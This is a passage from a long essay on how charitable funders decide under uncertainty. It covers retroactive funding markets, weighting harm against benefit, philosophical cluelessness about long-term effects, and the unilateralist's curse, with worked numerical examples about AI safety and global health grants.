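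Buyers who followed the designers' rule would judge projects by how they looked beforehand, so after a success in the example they would pay for 5 units of good instead of 100. But some buyers would ignore the rule, and hindsight could make the rest mistake a lucky success for a good bet. Denis Drescher, who designed the rule, wrote in a comment on *Being an individual alignment grantmaker* that he was not confident his remedies would be enough and hoped to combine five of them.

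Insurance would deal with the incentive more directly. If investors had to insure against all the harm a project might do, a fair premium in the example would be 10% of $1.5 million, or $150,000. That would leave them an expected $50,000, which matches the project's true value of +5. But an insurer would need a trusted panel to judge the harm afterwards, and no insurer could pay for a global catastrophe. Collateral has a similar limit. For it to have the same effect as full insurance, investors would have to put up $1.5 million for a project whose shares are worth $200,000.

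Short selling, or betting that the share price will fall, does not help. Commenters gave the example of a harmful project with a 10% chance of a success worth $1 million. Its shares are worth $100,000 on average, so anyone who sells them for less will tend to lose money, however much harm the project is likely to do.

The team building the market replied that prize contests have long rewarded results without regularly causing disasters. They also said that they could screen projects, delete listings or shut the whole market down, and that people wanting to reward dangerous work could already do so elsewhere. Critics answered that nobody was offering large retroactive rewards for work on catastrophic risks, so a successful market would create a new incentive and might inspire copies that no one could shut down. The critics have the stronger case where harm is hard to reverse, as with a dangerous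 publication that nobody can recall. Investors in ordinary start-ups also have limited liability, but customers can abandon a harmful product and victims can sue.

### Whether caution favours inaction and familiar applicants

MacAskill and Mogensen argue that if the duty not to harm gives the deaths we cause more weight than the deaths we prevent, almost anything we do seems wrong. Driving to the shops, for example, slightly delays other people, which changes when some of them conceive children and therefore which children are born. Over the generations, those children and their descendants will cause some fatal accidents and prevent others. They think the best way to escape this conclusion is to accept a demanding duty to improve the long-term future.

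A funder can avoid this conclusion by giving extra weight only to harm it can foresee. The limits St Jules suggested work this way, because an unpredictable chain of events leaves each person's prospects about the same. MacAskill and Mogensen reject a similar reply, so the dispute continues. But grantmakers worry about specific dangers, such as publishing a method for making a pathogen, and they can treat those differently from the remote effects that every action has.

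Even when harm is foreseeable, giving it extra weight makes the decision depend on what counts as doing nothing. A funder that counts losses double declines the example grant when a new applicant asks for it. But suppose the funder already supports an identical project and will renew the grant by default. Stopping it has a 20% chance of losing 100 units of good and a 10% chance of preventing 150 units of harm. With losses counted double, stopping scores 15 − 40 = −25, so the funder renews the grant, even though its prospects are the same as the new applicant's.

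St Jules (2024), in *Better difference-making views*, objects that such reasoning resembles a bias towards the status quo. One of his solutions is to measure each choice against the other and compare the results. In the example, funding scores −10 when measured against declining, while declining scores −25 when measured against funding, so the funder should make the grant. When the rule is simply to count losses double, this solution always gives the same answer as expected value, because the extra weight applies equally to both choices. A funder who wants to stay cautious therefore needs a reason to treat declining as special, such as the duty not to harm. A general wish for the world to be better is not enough. The duty not to harm gives no reason to favour existing grantees, since renewing a harmful grant is as much an action as making a new one.

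Uncertainty about newcomers gives familiar applicants a further advantage. Suppose a funder knows one applicant well enough to put 80% of the weight on its own estimate of +5 and 20% on the prior mean of −15. The result is +1, so the applicant gets the grant. If the funder makes the same estimate for a stranger but gives it 50% of the weight, the result is −5 and the stranger gets nothing. What the funder knows may justify the difference, but the stranger then has no chance to build a record.

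Small, reversible projects let a newcomer build a record without putting much at risk. 80,000 Hours similarly says that people can follow their unusual ideas in small tests but should consult widely when the stakes are high. It also warns that a failed project tends to do more damage to its field if it is large and well known, and cites the collapse of FTX. A cautious funder therefore has reason to examine its best-known applicants more closely as they grow.

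## The case that the sign of many grants cannot be known

Funders have to judge how likely a grant is to do harm, whether they maximise expected value or count harm double. Some philosophers think that for many grants the evidence supports only a range of probabilities. They think this range can be so wide that the grant looks good at one end and bad at the other, which they call cluelessness.

### Simple and complex cluelessness

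Every act has effects that nobody can foresee. Hilary Greaves, in *Cluelessness* (2016), gives the example of helping an old lady across the road, which slightly delays other people and so changes which children are born. Such effects don't die away over time, and they are unlikely to cancel out. If 10,000 independent effects are each equally likely to add or subtract one unit of value, the total will on average be about 80 units from zero.

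Greaves argues that these effects still give no reason to help or not to help. For every story in which helping the old lady leads to a murderous dictator in the 22nd century, there is an equally plausible story in which leaving her on the pavement does. The two deserve equal probability, so they cancel out in the expected value. She calls this simple cluelessness and thinks it is harmless.

Her argument relies on a principle of indifference, under which possibilities count as equally likely when there is no more reason to believe one than another. The principle contradicts itself if it is applied without limits. Someone who knows only that a book's cover is a single colour could put the chance of red at one half, because the cover is either red or not, or at one in ten, because it could be any of ten colours. Greaves concedes that nobody knows exactly how to restrict the principle, but points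 out that medical statistics could not work without some version of it. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited*, a reply to her paper, argues that her distinction fails and that even the simple cases are a problem.

Complex cluelessness arises when there are specific reasons to expect an act's indirect effects to be good, other specific reasons to expect them to be bad, and no clear way to weigh the two. Greaves's example is the Against Malaria Foundation. Its nets save children's lives, which affects population size, and there are serious arguments both that a larger population would be harmful and that it would be beneficial. Foreign donors who pay for health services may also weaken the pressure on governments to provide them. Because these arguments are not symmetrical, we cannot assume on grounds of symmetry that they cancel out.

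AI policy grants have the same structure. Muehlhauser thought that tighter regulation might reduce catastrophic risk and that it might favour developers in less careful countries, but his reasons for the two were quite different. A funder that doesn't know which reason is stronger cannot assume that they are equally strong.

### A grant with a range of probabilities

Greaves suggests representing this state of mind by a set of probabilities instead of a single one. Suppose a grant has a 10% chance of doing 50 units of good. It might also do 200 units of harm, and the evidence shows only that the chance of this is between 1% and 5%.

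| Chance of −200 | Expected value |
|---|---|
| 1% | +3 |
| 2.5% | 0 |
| 5% | −5 |

Under maximality, a rule that many philosophers use in such cases, one option ranks above another only if its expected value is higher at every probability in the range. Declining the grant is worth zero, which is better than −5 but worse than +3, so neither option ranks above the other and the funder may do either.

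This is different from a tie. If two grants were exactly equal, a small extra benefit from one would make it the better choice. But if this grant also brought a guaranteed benefit of one unit, its expected value would range from +4 to −4, and the rule would still not settle the choice. Greaves doubts that maximality explains why such choices feel uncomfortable, because it permits either option, just as it would for two identical tins of soup. She finds more promise in a different rule, under which it is indeterminate whether each option is permissible.

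One weakness is that the rule depends heavily on where the range ends. If the highest plausible chance of harm were 2.4%, the funder should make the grant, but at 2.6% the rule would not determine what to do. A funder who could not justify a single probability has to justify both ends of the range, which may be just as hard.

The philosopher Adam Elga raised another objection using a pair of bets, and it applies equally to grants. Suppose the chance that a proposed AI regulation would reduce risk is anywhere from 30% to 70%. A grant to its supporters does 15 units of good if the regulation helps and 10 units of harm if it doesn't. A grant to its critics does 10 units of harm if the regulation helps and 15 units of good if it doesn't. Each grant has an expected value between −2.5 and +7.5, so maximality lets the funder decline both, even though making both would guarantee 5 units of good.

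The example gives some support to Muehlhauser's decision to fund people who disagreed with one another, because the combined effect of two grants can have a clear sign even when the sign of each alone is unknown. The pair is guaranteed to do good only because each grant would do more good if it helped than harm if it backfired. If each would instead do either 10 units of good or 15 of harm, making both grants would guarantee 5 units of net harm.

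A funder who judges grants by their lowest plausible expected value would decline the original grant. In *Maximal cluelessness*, Mogensen (2019) objects to making this rule a requirement, because it would force people to act as if the most pessimistic estimate were correct. He thinks such pessimism may be reasonable but can hardly be required.

### Nets or wishes

Mogensen uses maximality to challenge a comparison that effective altruists regard as easy. The Make-A-Wish Foundation grants wishes to seriously ill children. One boy who had been treated for leukaemia spent a day in San Francisco as Batman's sidekick. A wish costs about $7,500 on average, while GiveWell estimated at the time that the Against Malaria Foundation could save a young child's life for about $4,500.

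The nets are clearly better if only these direct effects count. But Mogensen argues that nearly all of the difference in expected value comes from effects on the distant future. He cites a calculation by the philosopher Nick Bostrom in which reducing the risk of human extinction by one millionth of a percentage point is worth at least 100 million lives. If saving children from malaria changed that risk even slightly, the effect would far outweigh the direct benefit, and nobody knows whether the risk would rise or fall. Studies disagree even about whether lower child mortality makes populations grow, since parents may respond by having fewer children. Mogensen concludes that someone who cares equally about everyone and follows maximality need not prefer the nets.

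Funding projects aimed directly at the distant future does not solve the problem. Mogensen considers work to reduce extinction risk from AI or synthetic biology and finds no good evidence that such projects achieve their ultimate aims. He doubts that an impartial donor would be obliged to support them.

A clueless donor may still be able to rule out some options. Suppose the donor thinks that nets might do harm by increasing the population. If they do, family planning may be a better use of the money than either nets or wishes, and if they don't, nets are better than wishes. So granting wishes may not be the best choice in either case. Maximality can still permit it, because no single alternative is better at every probability that nets do harm. A rule that required a choice to be best at some probability would forbid it. Mogensen doubts that this helps much in practice, since family planning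 programmes also have uncertain side effects.

He admits he cannot prove that the range of reasonable probabilities is wide enough for his argument, and relies on the reader's intuition that it is. He is inclined to believe that effective altruists are right about which charities are best, but he knows of no theory that supports their ranking while giving serious weight to the distant future and accounting for how uncertain everyone is.

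### Effects that nobody has thought of

Greaves and Mogensen mostly discuss effects that people can name. DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, adds that people cannot conceive of many of the futures that matter. He calls this unawareness. The term also covers outcomes that people can describe only vaguely, such as "AI takes over", which could mean many different worlds, some far worse than others.

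DiGiovanni (2026), in a summary also titled *Cluelessness*, sets out the argument in three steps:

1. To prefer one act to another for the sake of everyone's welfare, a person needs some reason to expect that an ideal reasoner, who could add up all the consequences, would give it the higher expected value.
2. If a person's picture of the consequences is too coarse, there is no such reason.
3. Everyone's picture is that coarse, for every pair of acts.

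So nobody is justified in preferring any act to any other on these grounds. DiGiovanni holds that people can still be guided by honesty, compassion and other values that don't require adding up all consequences. His argument has less force for a funder who cares mainly about people alive today.

Much of the support for the third step comes from the history of effective altruism, whose members have repeatedly discovered considerations that reversed their view of what does good. DiGiovanni thinks more such discoveries are likely. He adds that intuition is a poor guide to superintelligent AI and space settlement because they are so unlike anything people have experienced.

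MacAskill and others reply that unknown effects are as likely to be good as bad and should cancel out. DiGiovanni answers that each discovery changes what people should expect about the effects not yet found, and that there is no reason for these changes to balance exactly. A reader, Robi Rahman, objects that if discoveries reveal a bias, people can correct for it and carry on. DiGiovanni replies that the discoveries point in several directions, and that the right overall correction is unclear.

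Another critic, Ngo, points out that everyday decisions also involve things nobody has thought of, yet people make them sensibly. DiGiovanni thinks the difference is one of degree. A person becomes clueless when comparing the options depends on arbitrary choices about how to fill in missing details, and he thinks only decisions about everyone's welfare across all time clearly reach that point. But how much detail a comparison needs is itself a matter of judgment, and a grantmaker could reasonably draw the line elsewhere. By any sensible standard, a grantmaker can judge how a grant will affect the number of researchers a programme trains next year, but may not be able to judge how it will affect humanity's survival.

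### Setting aside the effects one cannot assess

A natural response is to ignore whatever cannot be assessed and decide based on the rest. *Bracketing Cluelessness* (Kollin, Clifton, DiGiovanni and colleagues, 2025) turns this idea into a precise rule.

They use made-up figures for Mogensen's two charities. Nets are worth 10 units to one child, and a wish is worth 1 unit to another. Future generations lose 100 units if natural resources run out and gain 50 if they don't. The chance of running out is 30% if the donor pays for the wish, but anywhere from 30% to 80% if the donor pays for nets. The expected total is 6 units for the wish and between −60 and +15 for the nets, so maximality gives no verdict. Bracketing sets future generations aside, because nobody can tell which option is better for them, and favors the nets because 10 units is more than 1.

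The simplest version considers each person or group separately and ignores those for whom it is unclear which grant is better. This can lead a funder to choose a much worse grant. Suppose grant A gives one unit of benefit to the first of three villages and 10 to either the second or the third, depending on the rain. Grant B gives nothing to the first village and 20 to whichever of the other two A does not help. If nobody has any idea how likely rain is, it is unclear which grant is better for the second village or for the third. The funder therefore counts only the first village and chooses A, which always does 11 units of good, over B, which always does 20.

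Kollin and colleagues therefore prefer a version that looks for the largest groups for which the answer is clear. Here that group is all three villages, so the funder chooses B. In *Bottom-Up Bracketing*, Impartial Partially (2026) defends the simpler version, arguing that the reasons to help come from individual people and the total adds no separate reason.

Both versions can rank grants in a circle, with A above B, B above C and C above A, because each comparison may set different people aside. A funder who followed such a ranking could keep swapping one grant for another until it had something worse than it started with. Kollin and colleagues prevent this by ruling out some sequences of choices in advance. They concede that their solution may not always recommend gathering information when that seems plainly sensible.

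A deeper difficulty is how to divide up the effects. A funder might group them by person, region or year, and DiGiovanni has argued that this choice seems arbitrary. Malaria nets may be clearly good for the children who sleep under them, while their effect on those children's descendants is unclear. A funder who grouped effects by person would set aside only the descendants, but one who grouped them by family would set aside the children too.

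Bracketing's designers think it favours causes with near-term benefits, such as global health, because people are generally less clueless about those. If nobody can tell whether an AI safety grant raises or lowers the risk of an AI catastrophe, bracketing ignores the grant's effect on that risk, even though reducing the risk is why a funder would make the grant. The remaining benefits, such as a few researchers' salaries and skills, would look poor compared with those of malaria nets.

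Greaves and MacAskill doubt that funders are so clueless. In a 2021 paper on the long-term future, they wrote that any reasonable probability would put the benefit of work on AI risk above 0.001 lives saved per $100. Kollin and colleagues call this confidence unjustified and cite several ways that efforts to prevent catastrophes can backfire. Cutting nuclear arsenals could weaken deterrence, for instance, and studying new pathogens to prevent pandemics could help someone build a weapon. These examples show that harm is possible, but not that its chance is high enough, or unclear enough, to leave the sign of every such project unknown.

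### Acting without knowing the sign

Karnofsky said in his 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours that confidence in doing good tends towards "50+ε%", where ε is a very small positive number. He works on AI safety anyway, and even an advantage that small can be enough for someone who maximises expected value.

But when the expected advantage is tiny, even slight imprecision in the probabilities can leave its sign unknown. If a project will do either 1,000 units of good or 1,000 units of harm, and the evidence shows only that the chance of good is between 49% and 51%, the expected value is between −20 and +20 units. Karnofsky's position therefore requires some reason to think the odds are better than even.

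One defence is to settle on a best guess and act on it. Greaves allows that this may be the correct response, and DiGiovanni quotes two critics, Lewis and Shulman, who argue that precise estimates lead to better decisions in practice. Forecasters have a good record on some political questions, so a grantmaker has reason to trust a careful guess about whether a bill will pass, but no comparable record exists for a grant's total effect on the long-term future. The guess can also depend on how the funder expresses its uncertainty. In the example with a 1% to 5% chance of harm, the midpoint is 3%, which gives an expected value of −1. If the funder instead writes that range as 1 in 100 to 1 in 20 and takes the midpoint of 100 and 20, it gets 1 in 60, and the expected value is +1.7. Two funders with the same evidence could therefore make opposite decisions about the grant.

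A best guess works better when every reasonable way of making it gives the same sign, which is also the idea behind choosing robustly good projects. If the possible harm in the example were 80 units instead of 200, the expected value would range from +1 to +4.2, and the funder could make the grant without settling on a probability. However, a project is robust only against the possibilities that someone has considered. Promoting wisdom and cooperation is a popular candidate for a robust project. Elias Schmied, commenting on DiGiovanni's summary, doubted that the proposed dangers of this work could outweigh its obvious benefits, but DiGiovanni thinks the same unawareness affects it. Thorstad and Mogensen (2020) argue in *Heuristics for clueless agents* that clueless people can often rationally follow simple rules that ignore the distant future. DiGiovanni replies that a rule favouring one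 project gives no reason to think that project's total consequences are better, unless there is evidence that the rule tracks those consequences.

Paying for research helps when it can narrow the range enough to settle the sign. Suppose a study would show whether the chance of 200 units of harm was below 2% or above 3%. The first result would make the grant worth at least +1, and the second at most −1. If the funder would otherwise decline, a study that cost half a unit would be sure to be worth its cost on average only if the reassuring result were at least 50% likely. That probability may be unclear too. Some information arrives too late, because the effects of a grant on AI may take years to appear. Research can even widen the range by uncovering a danger that nobody had considered.

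Funders can also save their money and spend it once the evidence improves. Waiting makes most sense when the evidence is likely to improve soon and the opportunity will still be there. Work on AI often fails the second condition, because a company makes a design decision or a legislature passes a law while the funder is still deciding. Waiting also has indirect effects. If a large foundation holds off, other donors may do the same, or bolder donors may act in its place. It may be no easier to tell whether those effects are good than whether the grant is.

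## The case for deferring to other funders: the unilateralist's curse

A funder who declines a doubtful grant does not always stop the project, because a bolder funder may pay for it. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) modelled this problem, the unilateralist's curse, in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. They argued that people who could each act alone should do so less often than they would if they followed only their own judgment.

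One of their examples is the introduction of rabbits to Australia. In the mid-nineteenth century the country had almost no wild rabbits, though many people could have introduced them. In 1859 Thomas Austin, a wealthy grazier, imported a dozen or two, reportedly saying that a few could do little harm. Their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland. One landowner who thought the idea harmless was enough to cause this, even though the others had not introduced rabbits.

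### How the risk grows with the number of funders

Suppose that N funders consider the same project. Its true value, V*, is positive if the project would make the world better and negative if it would make it worse. Each funder's estimate is V* plus a random error, independent of the others' errors, and each funds the project if its estimate is above zero.

If V* is −1, a funder approves the project only if its error is greater than +1. More generally, it approves a harmful project if its error is greater than −V*. Let F(x) be the probability that an error is no larger than x. One funder then declines with probability F(−V*), and all N decline with probability F(−V*)^N. The chance that at least one funder pays is therefore

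1 − F(−V*)^N

Bostrom and his co-authors assume that the errors follow a bell curve with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 1. F(1) is then about 0.84, so a single funder approves a project worth −1 about 16% of the time. With five funders, the chance that at least one approves is 1 − 0.84^5, or about 58%.

| Number of funders | Chance of funding if V* = −2 | If V* = −1 | If V* = +1 |
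|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 16% | 84% |
| 2 | 4% | 29% | 97% |
| 4 | 9% | 50% | over 99.9% |
| 5 | 11% | 58% | over 99.9% |
| 10 | 21% | 82% | over 99.9% |

Extra funders also fund good projects that one funder would have missed, but that benefit soon runs out. Going from one funder to five raises the chance of funding the good project by 16 percentage points and the chance of funding the project worth −1 by 42. If projects worth +1 and −1 are equally common, the average value per proposal is 0.34 units with one funder, stays the same with two, starts to fall with the third, and reaches 0.21 with five.

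*The Unilateralist's Curse*, an earlier working paper by Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013), proved that the chance of a mistake climbs towards 100% as the number of funders, N, grows, unless the project is so bad that no possible error could make it look good. The model measures value in units of the typical error, so a project worth −2 does harm twice as large as the typical error in judging it. Funders will seldom mistake such a project for a good one. But if estimates of a speculative project are often wrong by an enormous amount, a project that would do enormous harm may count as only −1.

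### Why good intentions and unbiased estimates are not enough

The curse resembles a problem in auctions called the winner's curse. Suppose five companies bid for an oil field worth $10 million, and their estimates are right on average but have a standard deviation of $2 million. The highest of the five estimates will average about $12.3 million, so if each company bids its estimate, the winner will usually overpay. A project with several possible funders also goes to whoever values it most highly. But unlike an overoptimistic bidder, which loses its own money, an overoptimistic funder may harm other people.

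The optimizer's curse works the same way, except that one funder judges many projects and picks the one it has most overrated. In the unilateralist's curse, many funders judge one project, and the funder who most overrates it pays for it. Both problems arise when many funders each choose among many proposals.

The funders in the model all want the same thing and disagree only about whether the project would bring it about. Each is as likely to underrate a project as to overrate it. The group still errs more often towards funding, because a single high estimate is enough to fund a harmful project, while a low estimate has no effect if someone else's is high. As the group grows, the highest of its independent estimates gets further above the truth, even though their average gets closer to it.

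Optimism makes the curse worse. People tend to overrate ideas they thought of themselves, as *Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse* points out in discussing campaigns on behalf of AI systems that might deserve moral concern. A funder that helped design a project has the same reason to distrust its own enthusiasm. If funders were generally too pessimistic, the curse could offset some of their excess caution, but with enough funders, a harmful project would still be likely to get funded.

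### When any one funder can block a good project

In the spoiler case, a good project needs everyone's consent, so the most pessimistic person can block it. Bostrom and his co-authors illustrate this with a Norse myth in which the goddess of the underworld agrees to release the dead god Baldr if everything in the world weeps for him. One giantess refuses, and he stays dead. Their real-world example is the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution.

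The same arithmetic applies to vetoes of good projects. If five funders must all approve a project worth +1, there is a 58% chance that at least one will wrongly object. Aaron Scher's explainer, also titled *The Unilateralist's Curse*, gives the hypothetical example of a fund whose ten managers must be unanimous, so one doubter can stop a grant the other nine support.

Vetoes are one proposed remedy for the unilateralist's curse. In 2017, a reader of *Update on Effective Altruism Funds* suggested giving each fund manager three vetoes a year, and another proposed a league of donors who could collectively veto one another's donations. A third reader replied that vetoes have a unilateralist's curse of their own, perhaps a worse one. This objection holds if one person can veto a grant alone, but it is much weaker if a veto requires a majority.

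### The principle of conformity and shared deliberation

Bostrom and his co-authors propose a principle of conformity. People who could each start or block something on everyone's behalf should do so less often, by enough that the group would no longer be expected to act, or block, too often. The principle doesn't specify how to achieve this, but they describe three methods.

The simplest way to avoid the curse is for funders to share their evidence and reasoning before they decide. Suppose five funders value a project at +0.9, −0.2, −0.7, −1.0 and −1.5. If each acts alone, the first will fund it. If they share what they know and find no reason to trust one estimate more than another, the best joint estimate is the average, −0.5, and none of them will fund it.

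Consulting others can also make each funder's own judgment more reliable. *Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse* describes ten hypothetical organisations that each judge hard cases correctly 90% of the time. The chance that at least one misjudges a given case is about 65% (1 − 0.9^10). If criticism from colleagues and outsiders raised each organisation's accuracy to 97%, that chance would fall to about 26%. The figures are invented, but they show how modest improvements in each organisation's judgment can greatly reduce the risk when a single mistake is enough to cause harm.

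Funders often still disagree after hearing all the evidence. The mathematician Robert Aumann proved that people cannot disagree once their conclusions are common knowledge, but his proof assumes that they are perfectly rational and start from the same beliefs, and real funders start from different assumptions. Funders may also not know who else is considering the project, or be unable to discuss it safely. For example, a proposal to study a new way of making a pathogen may contain information that should stay secret.

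### Judging a grant as if everyone else had declined

A funder can reduce the risk without talking to anyone by assuming that it is decisive, meaning that its choice settles whether a project goes ahead. If another funder would pay anyway, approving the project does not change whether it happens. So each funder should judge the project as if all the others had looked at it and turned it down.

In the paper's example, projects are worth zero on average, with a standard deviation of 1, and the errors in funders' estimates have the same spread. Suppose two funders each consider a project, and one estimates its value at +0.54. Because true values and errors vary equally, Smith and Winkler's correction halves the estimate, giving an expected value of +0.27. A lone funder should therefore pay. But when there are two funders, this one's decision matters only if the other declined, which means the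 other's estimate fell below its threshold for paying. If that threshold is also 0.54, taking the refusal into account lowers the expected value from +0.27 to zero.

Both funders should therefore pay only for projects they estimate at more than 0.54. For any number of funders, the best threshold T is the one that maximises the average of

V* × (1 − F(T − V*)^N)

over all the projects they might see. With four funders it is about 1. At that threshold, the chance that at least one of the four pays for a project worth −1 falls from 50% to 9%, while the chance for a project worth +1 falls only from over 99.9% to 94%. Good projects survive because several funders are likely to rate them highly, and only one has to exceed the threshold.

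Sometimes a funder has only a yes-or-no signal, not an estimate to compare with a threshold. In the 2013 working paper, each actor sees a green or a red light, and a green light is right only 75% of the time. With enough actors, the group does better if each acts on a green light only some of the time. If good and bad projects are equally common, and the good ones help as much as the bad ones harm, five funders should each act on about 43% of their green lights. Most of them will see a green light for a good project, so it still has a fair chance of support.

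The curse also applies to timing. Several funders may agree that a political campaign should start eventually but disagree about when. Whoever pays first has probably underestimated the case for waiting, so a funder should ask why the others have not yet paid.

The curse in its original form therefore affects only naive funders, as *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* argues against looser accounts of it. But to calculate the exact thresholds, a funder must know how many other funders there are, how good projects are on average and how the other funders decide. Bostrom and his co-authors concede that the full calculation will usually be impractical.

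People do not seem to make the adjustment by instinct. *It Only Takes One* (Lewis, Allen and colleagues, 2024) reports eight experiments with 1,518 people, including elected policymakers, doctors, judges and AI researchers. Some considered imaginary scenarios, and others played games for money. They usually acted alone too often, going ahead when an action looked only slightly better than the alternative, even though others might have known more. Fear of being solely responsible for a bad result partly offset this tendency when few people could act and they knew the stakes were high.

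*Unilateralist*, a simulation Baldava built for a course in 2025 and fitted to data from the experiments, shows how the two tendencies might depend on group size. It recreates one of the games, in which a group opens box A unless somebody insists on box B, and each player has a private clue about which box holds the prize. Simulated players in a group of three insist on B if they are about 76% confident, close to the best threshold of 75%. In a group of 50 they require only about 77%, though the best threshold is about 97%. If funders behave like these players, a handful of them might already be about cautious enough, and the danger would come with larger groups.

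### Deferring in action but not in belief

Funders who disagree about a project, and do not trust themselves to adjust their estimates correctly, can still agree on who decides. Bostrom and his co-authors sum up this approach as "comply in action, defy in thought". A funder may still believe that a project is excellent and try to persuade the others, but does not fund it against the group's decision.

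Even an arbitrary rule helps, such as letting only the tallest person decide. The number of other people who could have acted then no longer matters, and a project worth −1 has a 16% chance of going ahead. But the rule ignores what everyone else knows, and hardly anyone would accept it. A more acceptable rule is to follow existing institutions, such as laws, professional customs or the screening procedures that scientific journals adopted for papers that might help people make biological weapons. However, institutions may be biased, and national laws only move the problem to the level of countries, where the most permissive one decides.

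If no suitable institution exists, the group can create one, as American microbiologists did in 1974 when they paused recombinant DNA research until they could agree on safety rules. Or it can take a majority vote. In the five-funder example, the project loses by four votes to one. One extreme opinion affects a vote less than it affects an average, and voting corrects for individual biases as long as the voters do not all share them. If a real vote is impossible, a funder can imagine one and fund the project only if it expects most of the others to approve. That works less well if optimists assume that everyone agrees with them.

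It is unclear who should vote. Restricting the vote to funders who could pay for the project excludes the people it would affect. It may also exclude the strongest sceptics, such as a foundation that considered funding a field, decided the work was dangerous and never hired the staff to do it. Including these groups would make the result fairer, but they may lack information that the active funders have. A funder that intends to pay regardless of the result should arguably be excluded, because it would not be giving up any of its freedom as the others would.

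Funders can also bargain. A funder that is eager to pay for a contested campaign might drop it if a funder that fears the campaign would do harm promises to drop a project the first considers harmful.

Bostrom and his co-authors compared the remedies for five actors by plotting the expected payoff at different values of V*. The table applies the same assumptions to projects worth −1 and +1. The last column gives the average value per proposal if the two kinds are equally common. An all-knowing funder would score 0.50.

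| How five funders decide | Chance of funding if V* = −1 | If V* = +1 | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each acts on its own estimate | 58% | over 99.9% | 0.21 |
| Any one can veto | under 0.1% | 42% | 0.21 |
| One arbitrary funder decides | 16% | 84% | 0.34 |
| Each uses the best threshold (about 1.13) | 8% | 95% | 0.43 |
| Majority vote | 3% | 97% | 0.47 |
| All estimates are averaged | 1% | 99% | 0.49 |

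A majority vote does almost as well as pooling all the information, and the funders only have to agree to vote and abide by the result. The higher threshold does nearly as well without any communication. These results assume that all five funders are equally competent and make independent errors, assumptions that favour voting and averaging. They also assume that each funder votes on its own judgment. If funders first adopt what they believe is the majority opinion, the vote adds little to the opinion of whoever spoke first.

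### What must hold for the model to fit grants

The model fits a grant best when one funder can pay the whole cost, the funders' errors are at least partly independent, the project would be the same whoever funded it, and the harm would be hard to undo. A small grant to publish research or launch a campaign may meet all four conditions, but other grants often fail at least one.

Large projects usually need more than one funder, and small ones sometimes do too. In 2017 the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, which supports researchers working on threats to humanity's survival, asked for $50,000. The Long-Term Future Fund gave all the money it had, about $14,800, and the rest came from a giving group and a personal donor-advised fund. If a project needs support from two of the model's five funders instead of one, the chance that a project worth −1 goes ahead falls from 58% to 18%, while a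 project worth +1 still has a more than 99% chance. *Funding Diversification is a Tradeoff* also recommends that charities aim well above the standard of their most permissive funder, and treats the need for a second funder as a useful check. But the check works only if the second funder makes its own assessment instead of trusting the first.

A reader of *Update on Effective Altruism Funds* objected that the curse does not apply to donations, because each donor can give as much or as little as it likes. The objection holds for projects whose effects are proportional to their budgets. If each of five funders can pay for only one-fifth of such a project, and V* is −1, the group does an average of 0.16 units of harm instead of 0.58. The objection is weaker for a publication or a provocative campaign, where a small first grant may do most of the damage.

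Funders who read the same reports and consult the same experts are likely to make correlated errors. If their errors were identical, five funders would be no more likely than one to approve a harmful project. If half of the variance in their errors comes from a shared source, the chance that at least one of the five approves a project worth −1 is about 41%, compared with 58% when their errors are independent. But the chance that a majority approves it rises from 3% to about 11%. Shared errors therefore make the curse milder but make deferring to the group less useful.

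The harm a project does can depend on who funds it. *Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse* argues that organisations with poor judgment are more likely both to start a harmful project and to run it badly. This matters less for grants, since the grantee does most of the work, but a funder may supply advice, supervision and credibility. A prominent foundation's support for an AI company could do more harm than the same sum from an unknown donor. A careful funder might also attach safeguards that a careless one would not. If the careless funder would certainly pay for the project otherwise, the careful one may do less harm by taking part than by deferring.

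The curse is less serious if harm can be undone, though it can still waste money and leave some funders paying to repair damage that others funded. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the argument but thinks that society often has ways to manage the problem. For instance, a researcher whose computer model identifies a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should usually pass it on, because later trials exist to catch dangerous drugs. Funders of early research can likewise rely on later checks, if those checks come before the damage. Armstrong thinks caution is most needed with rare disasters, poorly regulated activities and new technologies, and says that future AI belongs to all three groups.

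### One funder against ninety-nine

The best-known application of the curse to philanthropy came from a debate about whether to have more funders. After FTX collapsed in November 2022, Murphy (2022) suggested in *Proposal* that no single source should provide more than about 10% of the money in an important field, so that the field could survive the loss of its largest donor. Ofer replied in a comment that more funders would also make the curse worse. If 99 of 100 funders think a project would do harm but one thinks it would do good and can pay for it alone, the project goes ahead. Ofer's examples of such projects included a campaign for a particular regulation and a publication about the most promising ways to build human-level AI.

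In the model, if each of 100 funders has only a 1% chance of mistakenly approving a harmful project, there is still a 63% chance that at least one will approve it. A good project should win the approval of at least half of the funders on average, so the chance that 99 independent assessments would all wrongly reject it is practically zero. On these assumptions, a lone supporter should conclude that it has made a mistake.

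However, there may be fewer independent assessments than refusals. If all 99 funders relied on the same adviser, their objections amount to one opinion. If most of them never saw the proposal, their silence is almost no evidence about its merits. The refusals are also weaker evidence if the other funders have different values, because they might reject a project that would achieve what the lone supporter wants. Before deferring, the lone supporter needs to know who examined the project and why they declined.

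AI safety has far fewer than 100 large funders. *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big* lists Longview Philanthropy, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Astralis and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund as alternatives to Coefficient Giving. With five funders, the model still gives a 58% chance that a project worth −1 gets funded. But funders who share information or advisers will behave more like a smaller group. Some commenters on *Issues with centralised grantmaking* similarly argued that the risk depends on how much grantmakers communicate as well as how many there are.

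One commenter in that discussion suggested a limited form of deference. Funders would agree not to pay for projects that the others generally considered harmful, but could still back projects that the others merely considered unpromising. This would preserve much of what hits-based funders value about independence, since they could ignore many doubts about whether an idea will work and still stop when their peers independently warn of serious harm.

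## The case for acting independently

Deference can stop good projects as well as bad ones, and hits-based funders expect some of the best projects to look bad to most people. Critics accept the mathematics of the unilateralist's curse but dispute that funders should therefore defer. Some argue that a rational funder would allow for the curse without being told to defer. Others point out that people who defied the majority have often done a great deal of good.

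### Why a rational funder would back only some of the projects it likes

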